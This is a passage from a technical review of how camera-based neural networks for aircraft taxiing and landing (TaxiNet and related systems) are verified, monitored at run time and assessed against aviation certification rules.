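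The network also made unsafe estimates. In some training images the car was near the edge of the lane and facing outward, and the controller would have steered it off the road based on those estimates. The team left these cases out of the acceptable examples, so a contract can be correct even in a region where the network is known to violate it.

The proof of correctness also has a gap. The optimization program that acts as the teacher approximates trigonometric functions and sometimes returns false counterexamples, which are pairs that the tree already rejects. If it returned only false counterexamples, the team accepted the contract, though they acknowledge that this does not technically prove the contract safe.

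Since nobody can formally prove conformance, Astorga and colleagues recommend testing it on routes with extra sensors that measure the vehicle's true position. These tests can catch errors that checking whether the vehicle stays in its lane would miss. A bad estimate may do no harm on a dry road at low speed, but it still violates a contract that also covers higher speeds and wet roads.

### Finding the conditions in which landing is safe

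In the car study, the team chose the lighting and road types in advance. Li and colleagues had their analysis find the range of conditions. Their main test was a simulated aircraft landing by camera, starting 2.3 km from the touchdown point and 120 m above the ground. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes as it approaches.

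This contract gets both its centre and its radius from data. One regression predicts the average estimate for each state, and a second predicts a radius large enough to include a chosen share of the sampled estimates. The team wanted a true share of at least 90 percent and allowed for a sampling error of one percentage point at 99.9 percent confidence. By the formula above, this requires about 34,500 samples, and they used 40,000.

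The program then computes the reachable set for an aircraft whose estimates can lie anywhere in the contract. If the whole set stays inside the boxes, the program has found a correct contract. If the set is entirely outside them at some point, the program reports a counterexample. If only part of the set leaves, the program splits the starting region, removes some of the lighting conditions and learns a new contract for those that remain.

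After 12 rounds, the program found an irregularly shaped range of lighting in which the contract was correct and 92.4 percent of the sampled estimates conformed. In fairly bright surroundings, glare from the sun at certain angles hid the runway points, so the program excluded that combination. In dimmer surroundings, the extra light from the sun at the same angles helped, and landing was safe. An engineer who set separate limits for brightness and sun angle would miss this interaction.

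All 30 test landings in the approved conditions met the requirement. Eight of the ten landings in excluded conditions failed, which suggests that the program's exclusions were not needlessly strict. But the approved landings are weaker evidence than the word "proof" implies, because the theorem requires every estimate to conform, and 410 of the 30,000 estimates in those runs (about 14 per landing) did not. One aircraft left the computed reachable set, although it stayed within the boxes. Thirty successes alone are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

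In the group's second test, a simulated drone flew through a series of gates in fog and changing light. Only 72.4 percent of the sampled estimates met the drone's contract, but all 20 test flights in the approved conditions were safe, while 19 of 20 in other conditions failed. Both systems evidently tolerate more errors than their contracts allow. Nothing in the contracts accounts for this extra tolerance, so it has been observed but not proved.

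Closing this gap by sampling would take a lot of data. Suppose a taxi run involves 100 images, and the chance of one or more estimates falling outside the contract has to be below 1 in 1,000. If errors on different images can be related in any way, the simplest safe target is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a violation for each image. Showing this at 99.9 percent confidence would take about 690,000 independent images with no violations, or about 35 billion images with the group's formula. Both numbers apply only if the images come from the same conditions and positions the aircraft will encounter.

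### Before or after the network exists

Computing a weakest assumption requires no images and no network. *Refining Perception Contracts* contrasts weakest assumptions with perception contracts in this respect, describing the former as "completely agnostic of the actual perception components". Boeing could compute one while designing the controller, give it to the engineers who build the network, and keep it when they retrain. It applies in every kind of weather because it doesn't depend on how errors arise. However, engineers cannot tell from it alone whether any network is good enough, and its exactness comes from using a small, discrete model.

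A contract describes where a given network works well enough, and it can handle continuous motion in six or twelve dimensions. But a new network, camera or set of conditions requires new measurements and perhaps a new contract. A contract is also stricter than it needs to be because, as Astorga and colleagues point out, it is a subset of the largest possible set of tolerable errors, which may be too complicated to write down in a simple logic. The weakest assumption describes that largest set, but only for a model coarse enough that every case can be listed.

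A weakest assumption, or the local specifications derived from it, could set the target for a network, and a contract learned from images could show in which states and conditions the network meets it. For TaxiNet, the first step, setting the target, has been done for a coarse model.

### From an estimate back to the truth

An aircraft in operation has an estimate of its state but not the true state, so it cannot look up which estimates a contract allows. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) therefore reversed the mapping in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*. Their inverse contract takes an estimate and returns a region that should contain the true value. They tested it on a real quadcopter that had to find a pad and land on it. A small neural network trained on 5,000 measurements produced the region.

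If the region was too large, the quadcopter moved closer and measured again. If it was small enough, the quadcopter landed. It landed safely in all ten trials, while the same procedure without the learned regions failed in nine. The main source of error was a delay between the camera and the system that tracked the quadcopter's position. With the delay used in training, the true value was outside the region in 0.19 percent of test measurements. When Sun and colleagues increased the delay, this rose to 11.05 percent, a change that nothing in the contract would have revealed.

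More recent work extends what contracts can prove. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, require the system to converge on its target as well as stay safe, and look for the range of conditions in which it does. They applied the method to automated landing with both rendered images and images from Google Earth. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses contracts during operation to work out which states are possible and chooses a control action for the riskiest of them. It still checks conformance only on recorded data. A statistical bound can be used to estimate how often a network is likely to conform. Such a bound can come from the formula above or from conformal prediction, which sets error limits from past errors. But a basic bound assumes that future images resemble the sample, and the quadcopter's camera delay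 shows how easily that assumption can fail.

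## Monitors that watch the network during operation

A run-time monitor is meant to catch the network's mistakes while the aircraft is moving, before they take it off the pavement. The guard built from rules about neurons and the monitors that enforce a weakest assumption are examples. Four other designs for centerline tracking each check something different: the aircraft's position, the camera image, the estimates over time, or the set of states that an image might show.

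### Checking the position with other sensors

Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace placed Boeing's network inside a run-time assurance architecture. The idea comes from F3269-17, an ASTM standard for unmanned aircraft. A complex function that nobody can fully verify handles normal operation, while simpler, verifiable software monitors it and can take over. Cofer's team relied on the network for performance and on the monitors for safety.

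Three of the monitors estimate the cross-track error without a neural network:

- The satellite monitor adds up the velocity measured by GPS. The system prefers this estimate when it is available.
- The vision monitor looks for the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS fails or becomes less accurate than the vision estimate, and it also corrects the GPS position.
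- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the last good estimate. The system uses it only when the other two are unavailable.

The inertial monitor comes last because its errors grow fastest. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in the sideways acceleration shifts its position estimate by 0.5 m after 10 seconds and by 4.5 m after 30. A constant velocity error of 0.05 m/s would shift the satellite estimate by 1.5 m after 30 seconds.

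A selector picks the monitor with the most confident estimate. A contingency manager then commands normal, slow or halt, based on where the aircraft is and where it would stop if it braked now. Suppose the aircraft taxis at 5 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s² and points 10 degrees outward. It needs 12.5 m to stop and moves 2.2 m sideways while braking. If the monitor's estimate may be wrong by 2 m and the edge is 10 m from the centerline, the aircraft has to start braking by the time its estimated distance from the centerline reaches 5.8 m. At half the speed, it moves only about 0.5 m sideways while stopping, so it can wait until 7.5 m. Slowing down also gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to become more certain, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops.

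A fourth monitor checks whether the current image resembles the network's training data. It is meant to let the aircraft resume after a temporary slowdown or halt.

Cofer's team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that the code meets them. The proof covers only the logic that chooses an estimate and a command, so it can't establish that the estimate is accurate or that a monitor's reported confidence is justified.

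The team demonstrated the system by having its badly trained networks taxi at times of day missing from their training, the morning-only network at 4 pm and an afternoon-only one at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no rate of missed failures or needless stops.

A monitor can be much less accurate than a system that steers, so satellite navigation and ordinary image processing can monitor the network without being able to replace it. Steering by an estimate that is good to 2 m would make the aircraft wander, but that estimate is enough to keep it from reaching an edge 10 m away. One potential problem Cofer lists is that engineers may not always be able to find monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they can, because satellites supply an independent position and the backup only has to brake.

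### Computing which starts end in failure

A monitor that only has the camera image needs a way to tell which images are dangerous. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal computed a backward reachable tube, the set of all starting states from which the aircraft leaves the runway within a given time. They used the later steering law and images from the X-Plane simulator. They call the network convolutional but refer to Katz and colleagues for its details, which suggests it is the small network with its usual preprocessing.

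The calculation gives every state *x* a margin *l*(*x*) = 10 − |*p*|, the distance in metres to the runway's edge. The value of a state is the smallest margin that the aircraft will have between now and the final time *T*:

$$V(x,t) = \min_{t \le \tau \le T} l(x(\tau))$$

If the value is zero or less, the aircraft reaches the edge and the state belongs to the tube. The value can be computed backward in time. At the final time it equals the margin, and for each earlier moment

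$$V(x,t) = \min\{\, l(x),\; V(x', t+\Delta t) \,\}$$

where *x*′ is the state a short step later. An aircraft 9.5 m from the centerline has a margin of 0.5 m, but if the next step takes it to a state with a value of −0.3, its own value is −0.3 too. Chakraborty and Bansal solved the continuous form of this rule, called a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, with an existing software toolbox.

The only unknown is the steering command in each state, which depends on the camera image. The analysis therefore rendered an image at every point of a grid with 101 values each for cross-track error, heading error and distance along the runway, and passed all of these roughly 1.03 million images through the network. The whole analysis took 6.5 hours, while simulating a separate run from every grid point would have taken an estimated 67.5 days. Simulation is slower because it has to render new images throughout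 every run, whereas the backward calculation renders each image once and reuses the result.

Unlike the sets in the proofs with generated images, this tube is not an over-approximation. The grid points are 1.5 m apart along the runway and 0.22 m apart across it, and the method fills in the values between them. If a paint mark causes network errors only between two grid points, the analysis can miss them. However, the analysis uses full simulator pictures instead of a learned imitation.

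### What misled the network

Chakraborty and Bansal also computed the tube for perfect estimates, so they could attribute any further failures to the network. Many of these failures were near the edges, with more on the right, where the wing camera sees less of the runway.

A subtler failure occurred when the aircraft started about 110 m down the runway, right of the centerline. The network mistook a painted strip at the side of the runway for the centerline and steered the aircraft toward it and off the pavement. When the researchers covered the strip in the image with a patch of runway colour, the aircraft taxied successfully. Random search found this failure once every 145 simulations on average.

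At night the strip in this spot was too dim to mislead the network, so the aircraft stayed on the runway. To check this explanation, the researchers varied only the brightness of the strip in the night image. The error in the position estimate shrank as the strip got darker. At 190 m, however, some starting positions near the left edge were safe in the morning but failed at night because the centerline was too dark to see.

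In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) extended the analysis to three times of day, two types of cloud and five runways. Adding such conditions to a grid multiplies its size, so they trained a neural network for each runway to approximate the value *V*. Training penalizes the network wherever its output violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. This method took about 15 hours, compared with 19 for a grid, but the network adds another source of approximation error.

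On the runway described in detail, neither cloud nor the aircraft's evening shadow made much difference. In contrast, Fremont and colleagues had found that the afternoon shadow made a version of TaxiNet from Boeing steer badly off course. The preprocessing may explain the difference, since it averages the image and makes clear and overcast pictures look alike. A list of conditions that are dangerous for one TaxiNet network is therefore a poor guide to which conditions are dangerous for another.

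### A detector trained on the failures

The tube requires the aircraft's true state and hours of computing, so it can't serve as a monitor. In *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023), Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal used it to label training data instead. They computed tubes for three runways at 9 am and 9 pm, under clear and overcast skies, and drew 20,000 images from each of the 12 combinations. They labeled an image dangerous if the aircraft's state when it was taken was in the tube. They then trained an image classifier, EfficientNet-B0, on all 240,000 images to predict the label from the image alone.

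These labels differ from a list of images on which TaxiNet makes large errors, because in some states the aircraft recovered from a large error, and in others a small error was enough to take it off the runway. The team also tried a common way to detect uncertainty, an ensemble of five copies of TaxiNet trained from different starting weights. The copies disagreed near the middle of the studied range, where the aircraft was safe, and agreed on wrong answers in some states that led to failure.

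They tested the detector at 5 pm, a time absent from its training, on the three familiar runways and two new ones. (The paper's key calls the first weather condition "cloudy", but the tests used clear and overcast skies, so it presumably means clear.)

| Runway | Dangerous images caught, clear / overcast | All images classified correctly, clear / overcast |
|---|---|---|
| Grant County | 91.5% / 92.2% | 95.9% / 97.0% |
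| Atlanta | 97.4% / 95.9% | 98.2% / 98.0% |
| Eielson, Alaska | 93.2% / 93.7% | 97.7% / 98.0% |
| Newark (new) | 96.3% / 94.2% | 96.3% / 96.7% |
| San Francisco (new) | 90.3% / 90.6% | 89.7% / 90.6% |

The detector thus missed between 2.6 and 9.7 percent of the dangerous images. The table doesn't give the false alarm rate, but the overall accuracy figures limit what it can be, because overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracy on dangerous images and the accuracy on safe ones. At San Francisco under a clear sky, overall accuracy was lower than accuracy on dangerous images, so the detector must have done even worse on safe images, raising false alarms on more than 10 percent of them. At Grant County, if about a quarter of the images were dangerous, as in one test case there, the false alarm rate was 1 to 3 percent.

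The detector made most of its mistakes near the border of the tube, where two almost identical images can have opposite labels. A miss there may not be fatal, because the camera of an aircraft heading off the runway keeps taking dangerous images. Each one gives the detector another chance, though with less room to stop. Mistakes with a lasting cause are worse. One test runway had yellow lines that confused TaxiNet, and the detector often missed these failures because no training runway had such lines. The monitor and the network can both fail on a kind of marking that neither has seen.

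The labels also have a time limit, because Gupta and colleagues computed the tubes for 8 seconds, or 40 m of taxiing. An image counts as safe if the aircraft is still on the runway at the end of that time, even if it leaves a moment later.

### A gentle brake

Each time the detector raises an alarm, the fallback lowers the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s. On one Grant County test case, this cut the share of starting states that lead to failure from 25.75 to 18.24 percent. If those percentages cover the whole grid, which extends to 11 m on either side, about 9 percent of the grid is already past the 10 m edge, where no monitor can help. Failures among the other states would then have fallen by almost half.

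Stronger braking might have prevented more of them. With the detector running, the system processed 25 images per second. If every image raised an alarm, the aircraft would slow by 0.25 m/s each second and take 20 seconds and 50 m to stop from 5 m/s. If it kept pointing 10 degrees outward, it would move 8.7 m sideways while stopping. But braking this gently makes a single false alarm almost harmless.

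The motion model probably makes the fallback look better than it is. In the printed equations, the rate of turn depends only on the steering command, but the rate of turn of a real aircraft steered by its front wheel falls in proportion to its speed. A simulated aircraft that slows down can therefore turn in less space than a real one could.

### Setting the alarm for a chosen miss rate

The 2023 detector had no guaranteed catch rate. Chakraborty and colleagues added one with conformal prediction, a statistical method that chooses a threshold from examples held back from training. The detector gives each image a danger score. The researchers collect *n* dangerous images that it hasn't seen, rank them from the highest score to the lowest, and set the alarm threshold at the score in place

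$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where *α* is the miss rate they are willing to accept. With 99 images and a miss rate of 5 percent, the threshold is the 95th highest score. If a new dangerous image comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the joint ranking. It therefore has at least a 95 percent chance of scoring high enough to raise the alarm:

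$$\Pr(\text{alarm} \mid \text{dangerous image}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The argument works for any detector, however bad, because a bad one gets a very low threshold. That low threshold causes false alarms, which the guarantee doesn't limit. The guarantee also doesn't cover images from a different source, so it would not have applied to the runway with yellow lines unless the 99 images included some like it.

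### From safety boundaries to rules about time

He and Schumann also analysed failures in X-Plane before building a monitor, but their monitor consists of explicit rules that an engineer can read. It combines two NASA tools: SYSAI, which learns where the taxiing system is safe, and R2U2, which checks rules during operation.

SYSAI's statistical model is a collection of regression trees. Each tree divides the range of conditions into regions and fits a simple formula in each one, for example to predict the largest cross-track error in a run from the aircraft's starting position and heading. The program updates the trees after every simulated run and, as in NASA's earlier search for failures, concentrates new runs near the border between safe and unsafe conditions. It then fits a simple shape, such as an ellipse, to the safe region, so that a flight computer can check almost instantly whether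 a point lies inside it.

The border depends on the chosen limit. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, a forerunner to this work, He, Schumann and Yu varied that limit for one network. Almost every run exceeded a limit of 30 feet (9.1 m), about half exceeded 40 feet (12.2 m), and none exceeded a much larger one. Runs that started left of the centerline went better than those that started right of it, the same asymmetry that Chakraborty and Bansal found. The system can thus meet the 40-foot limit used for the later safety region from favourable starts. Whether that limit is safe depends on the width of the pavement.

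R2U2 evaluates formulas in temporal logic, which can express how long a condition lasts. One rule is

$$\neg\, \square_{10\,\text{s}} \,(p > p_{\text{lim}} \wedge \theta > 0)$$

The square means "throughout the last 10 seconds". The aircraft must not be more than *p*lim to the right of the centerline and pointing further right for that long. Other rules raise an alarm in the following cases:

| What the rule checks | Condition for an alarm |
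|---|---|
| Start | Position or heading outside the learned safe region |
| Frozen estimates | Neither estimate changes for some time |
| Jumping estimates | An estimate changes faster than an aircraft could move |
| Weaving | The cross-track error swings back and forth regularly |
| Time of day | Earlier than 9 am or later than 2:30 pm |
| Lens | A dark patch stays in a critical part of the image |

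The rule about jumps gives the system some of the memory that the network lacks. Most rules ignore brief violations, because the controller usually corrects them and flagging them would cause too many false alarms.

After an alarm, the system first looks for another network. He and Schumann had two, one more accurate overall and the other less sensitive to dirt on the lens. If a dark patch appears where it impairs the first network, the system switches to the second, and another rule limits how often it switches back and forth. If neither network is suitable, a fallback takes over. The forerunner paper suggests dead reckoning, which estimates the position from speed and direction, or stopping and calling a remote operator.

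A 10-second wait can be too long. At 5 m/s, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees outward moves 8.7 m sideways in that time. If the edge is 10 m from the centerline, *p*lim would have to be 1.3 m or less to catch the aircraft before it crosses the edge, and at 1.3 m it would have no room left to brake. The rule on time of day is also loose, because He and Schumann found that performance drops after 2 pm.

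A more basic weakness is that most of the position rules use the network's own estimates. The navigation system supplies the starting point and the speed, but the later cross-track and heading errors come from the network. If the network reports every position 3 m too far to the left, the aircraft will settle 3 m to the right of the line while its estimated position is centred. The estimates move normally and stay small, so the error might not trigger any of the rules in the table. Cofer's satellite monitor would detect the offset if its own error was small enough.

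He and Schumann measured the taxiing system's performance under various conditions but reported no miss rate or false alarm rate for the rules.

### Allowing only actions that suit every possible state

The monitors described so far pass on the network's estimate unless they detect a problem. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025), the network instead returns a set of possible states for each image, and a shield permits only the actions that are safe in all of those states.

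The study used the same 15 states and three steering commands as Păsăreanu and colleagues. The images came from the camera of a simulated TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, on a model taxiway. The perception network was new, trained on part of a 5,500-image collection, so the results are not about the Boeing network or the small one.

To build the sets, the researchers applied conformal prediction to the probabilities that the network assigns to the possible states. In the standard algorithm, they look up the probability that the network gave to the true state in each of 825 held-back images, and rank these values to find a cutoff. For a new image, the set contains every state whose probability reaches the cutoff. If *o* is the image, *s* the true state and *R*(*o*) the set, then

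$$\Pr(s \in R(o)) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

For 99.5 percent coverage, the cutoff is the fourth-lowest of the 825 values, so a few unusual images determine how large all the sets are.

The shield comes from a model of the motion in which the aircraft carries out each command correctly 90 percent of the time. For every state and action, the PRISM model checker computes *σ*(*s*, *a*), the lowest probability of failure within a few steps that any later choice of actions could achieve. The shield permits an action if this is no more than a chosen limit *λ* in every state of the set:

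$$\text{permitted actions} = \{\, a : \sigma(s,a) \le \lambda \ \text{ for all } s \in R(o) \,\}$$

Suppose the set contains only "far left, pointing left". Turning right is then the only permitted action, since going straight would take the aircraft off the taxiway and turning left would break the heading limit. But if the set also contains a state in which the aircraft points right, a right turn could break the heading limit on that side, which leaves the aircraft with no permitted action.

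### What the coverage guarantee leaves open

The guarantee holds only if new images come from the same distribution as the held-back ones. Scarbro and colleagues point out that the shield undermines this condition, because it changes where the aircraft goes and therefore which images the camera takes. They suggest collecting new images with the shield in place and repeating the procedure, but leave that to future work.

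Coverage is also an average over all images. A network's sets could meet the 99 percent target overall but omit the true state much more often when the aircraft is far from the centerline, where the mistake matters most. Coverage also applies to one image at a time, so over 30 images with 99 percent coverage each, the chance that at least one set omits the true state can be as high as 30 percent.

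The team proved a bound for the whole run only for perfect perception. If every permitted action has a failure probability of at most *λ*, and the aircraft starts safe and never gets stuck, the chance of failure within *n* steps is at most

$$1-(1-\lambda)^n$$

With *λ* = 0.1, the strictest limit in the experiments, this bound is 96 percent over 30 steps, which is too high to be much use. A bound of 1 percent would require a *λ* of about 0.0003. The team has not yet proved a bound for either single actions or whole runs when the network makes mistakes.

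They used a model to calculate how well the shield works. They counted how often the network returned each set in each true state, then used PRISM to follow the probabilities for up to 30 steps. The model treats errors in successive images as independent. They compared the shield with one that trusted the network's single best estimate. Coverage targets of 95, 99 and 99.5 percent generally made failure less likely, and more so at higher coverage. But the two higher targets also produced larger sets, which left the aircraft stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than with the single-estimate shield. At 95 percent, it rarely got stuck and completed more runs than with that shield.

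### Missed failures and needless stops

In all four designs, a lower threshold or a larger set catches more failures but also causes more unnecessary stops. Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm on 1 percent of safe images, which is about the detector's best rate. A five-minute taxi at one image per second produces 300 images. If the alarms were independent, 95 percent of such trips would have at least one false alarm.

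Most alarms would also be false, because dangerous moments are much rarer in normal taxiing than in the tests. In the Grant County test case, a quarter of the states were dangerous. If only one image in 1,000 were dangerous and the monitor caught 95 percent of those, more than 90 percent of alarms would be false. Anyone responding to the alarms would soon be tempted to ignore them.

Waiting for several alarms in a row helps only if the false alarms are isolated. If they have a lasting cause, like the guard's repeated rejections, waiting just delays the response to real failures. An aircraft moving at 5 m/s and pointing 10 degrees outward gets another 1.7 m closer to the edge in two seconds. A position from a different sensor is more helpful, because a shadow on the runway doesn't affect a satellite receiver.

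### When the aircraft cannot stop

False alarms from these monitors are tolerable because a taxiing aircraft can stop within a few metres and wait for help. But an aircraft stopped on an active runway is in the way of others, so Cofer's team made it a goal to avoid unnecessary stops there.

An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so for their next test problem, airborne collision avoidance, Cofer's team included a second, conventional avoidance function that could take over from the network. Because this backup has to do the same job as the network, it is much harder to build and verify than a brake command.

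The first seconds after landing are nearly as difficult. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, studies a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft aligned with the runway after touchdown. Like TaxiNet, it estimates sideways distance and heading from camera images. An aircraft that touches down at 60 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 900 m to stop. A constant heading error of one degree would carry it almost 16 m sideways over that distance, so a halt command would come too late. The proposed design has three cameras, on the nose and both wings, and one of its two versions lets a person override the autopilot.

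*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a landing network that outputs an uncertainty with each estimate, so that other software can detect faults. If the software detects a fault early enough in the approach, the aircraft can still climb away and try again.

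## What aviation certification asks for and what TaxiNet supplies

A company that wanted to sell a system like TaxiNet would need a regulator's approval, and the evidence it had to provide would depend on how much harm the system could do.

### How regulators approve aircraft software

Engineers first list the ways a function can fail and rate each by its worst likely effect. The rating determines how often the failure may happen. It also sets the design assurance level, which determines how strictly engineers must develop and check the software involved. The table gives the usual values for large airliners. Small aircraft have looser limits.

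| Severity of the failure | Assurance level | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed to show this by testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

The last column is for 95 percent confidence. Thirty million hours is more than 3,400 years, so testing alone cannot show that a system meets the stricter limits. Engineers calculate failure rates for parts that break at random, but software makes the same mistake whenever the same conditions recur. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, therefore focuses on how developers produce the code. Developers derive detailed requirements from the system's requirements, write code to meet them, and keep records that link each piece of code to a requirement and each requirement to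 a test. They also check that the tests exercise all the code.

TaxiNet's steering law fits this process easily. A requirement can specify the correct command for any offset and heading, one line of code can implement it, and a few tests can confirm that the code is correct.

The perception network does not fit the certification process. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) explains that training breaks the chain of requirements. Nobody can derive a requirement for an individual weight or trace that weight back to what the aircraft has to do. Measuring how much code the tests exercise doesn't help much either, because a network performs nearly all of its arithmetic on every image. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the mismatch to development that starts from data instead of requirements.

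The FAA still expects much of the existing system to apply. The program that runs a trained network is ordinary software, and developers can check it against the trained model in the usual way, so only the model needs a new kind of evidence. The agency also distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in operation, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. It expects its current regulations to be adequate for learned systems, including TaxiNet, but thinks learning systems may need new ones.

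### The rules in late 2026

The detailed European rules for machine learning are still proposals. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) classifies AI systems by the role people play. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system acts under human oversight, and a Level 3 system operates with little or no human intervention in real time. An aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway would probably be Level 2 with a supervising pilot and Level 3 without one.

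EASA's guidance covered the first two levels by March 2024. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed new issue that adds Level 3, including operations with no person present, and took comments until 12 August. Formal rulemaking began in November 2025, when EASA proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes this as the first of two stages, the second of which is meant to connect the specifications to existing aviation rules. In September 2026 EASA was still working on applying them to individual fields of aviation, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

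The FAA agrees on criteria with each applicant and generalizes from experience. In its 2024 roadmap, it planned papers on specific uses of machine learning for early 2026 but gave no date for general advisory circulars. It estimated that regulators might agree on methods for highly critical learned systems in three to five years. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still recommends developing new standards and certification processes for AI.

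Both regulators take part in international work on standards. In 2019 the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee to write a standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025 the committee's target date was June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In late October 2026 the standard was still a draft, and EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, gave a target date of 31 December. Companion documents with supporting information and example uses are due in mid-2027.

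### A landing system tested with the FAA

The Swiss company Daedalean had a camera-based system assessed much more broadly than TaxiNet. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) describe the year-long project with the FAA in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*. The system finds a runway in a camera image and crops a 128-by-128-pixel square around it. Four neural networks each estimate six numbers that describe the runway's outline. Ordinary code combines their results, then uses the outline and the runway's known width to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation. A Kalman filter combines each new estimate with a prediction based on the aircraft's motion, so the system, unlike TaxiNet, also uses information from earlier images.

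The developers followed a process called learning assurance, which Daedalean had worked out with EASA. It adds requirements for data to the usual requirements for hardware and software. Developers collect separate images for training and testing, train the network, and measure its errors on the test images. They measure the errors again after converting the network to run on the aircraft's computer, because the conversion can change its behaviour. An independent check then confirms, among other things, that nobody used the test images for training.

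On 31 March 2021 a pilot flew eighteen approaches in Florida over two flights, with FAA staff observing. Some of the runways were in the training data and others were not. The system performed well on most approaches, but several things went wrong:

- On two approaches to an unfamiliar runway, a parallel runway came into view first. The system never locked on to the right one, and it gave no guidance because its estimated uncertainty was too high.
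- During sharp turns it lost the runway for a few seconds. The prototype's computer could search for the runway only once every 1.4 seconds.
- Between airports it briefly tracked a river, whose two bridges looked like the ends of a runway.
- An incorrect runway width in the database made it underestimate the aircraft's distance and height.
- In the evening it failed to detect a runway that the FAA pilots could see.

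Eighteen approaches are too few to establish a failure rate. Even if none had failed, the true rate could be as high as 15 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The flights were more useful for finding faults outside the network, such as the database error, that a test of single images would miss. The detector meant to reject unfamiliar images was unfinished and switched off. In later tests on recorded images, it accepted about 96 percent of valid runway pictures, and about 1 percent of the pictures it accepted were false detections.

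### Where the system works, and what data shows it

EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely within a declared operating domain, the conditions its designers intend it for. For example, Daedalean's limits include a distance of 0.3 to 2 nautical miles from the runway, visibility of at least 4 km, and the sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon.

The TaxiNet studies share no such definition. The closest equivalent is the Scenic program of Fremont and colleagues, which gives a range for each of six conditions. It describes the conditions they tested, though, and the network failed in many of them. A developer could use these failures to narrow the domain, for example by excluding early mornings, clear afternoons and runway crossings. This would make the system safer but much less useful, since an aircraft often has to taxi across a runway.

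A developer also has to show that the data covers the domain. Balduzzi and colleagues divided the range of each of three position variables into ten parts, giving 1,000 boxes, and found images in about 700 of them. Most of the empty boxes represented flight conditions too dangerous to collect data in. By the same measure, the images used to build the TaxiNet image generator covered less than two thirds of the proof's cells, although those cells are much finer. A simulator can easily fill such gaps for a taxiing aircraft, but then the developer must show that simulated images are close enough to real ones.

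Besides covering every box, the data should contain each condition about as often as the aircraft will meet it. The Boeing network estimates headings much better in bright images than in dark ones, so its overall score depends on the proportion of each. Boeing considered its images representative, but the published studies don't compare them with actual operations to confirm this.

### How wrong the network may be on new images

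Regulators also want to know how much worse a network could do on new images than on its test images. For errors that follow a bell curve, Balduzzi and colleagues use the bound

$$|\mu - \hat\mu| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\,\mathrm{erf}^{-1}(1-\delta)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *μ* is the true average error, *μ̂* the average on *n* test images, *σ* the standard deviation of the errors and *δ* the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The inverse error function, erf⁻¹, grows slowly as *δ* shrinks, so even very high confidence is practical. With a million images, the margin for each of the six numbers is 0.029 times the uncertainty that the networks predict for an image, and the chance that any of the calculated bounds is wrong is one in 10 million.

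This result is an illustration, because the team did not have a million test images and assumed that such a set would give the same errors as their smaller validation set. They estimated that collecting the images would take 46 hours of flying and that labelling them would take 20 people about six weeks. They also left out one runway where the errors were clearly biased, a bias probably caused by too little training data. A real assessment could not leave that runway out unless the operating domain excluded such runways.

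More importantly, the formula bounds the average error, but accidents come from rare, large errors. Estimating how often those occur requires errors to follow the bell curve far from its centre, where the measured errors deviated from it most.

Păsăreanu and colleagues' confidence intervals and the conformal prediction used in later monitors address the same demand for TaxiNet. The Boeing network put 30 percent of its 11,108 images in the wrong heading class. If the images were independent, the true error rate would be at most about 32 percent, with 99.9 percent confidence. But they may not be independent, because Kadron and colleagues found a run of 65 successive images with the same kind of error. If only one image in 65 added new information, the limit would rise to 44 percent. Neither limit would be acceptable, so the error rate is a bigger problem for this network than the uncertainty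 about it.

### Robustness and explanations

TaxiNet research provides its most precise evidence on robustness, through Marabou's proofs and adaptive stress testing. It has not shown which pixel changes a real camera will produce. Daedalean's flights covered fewer cases but included real sun glare, fading light and deliberately abrupt manoeuvres.

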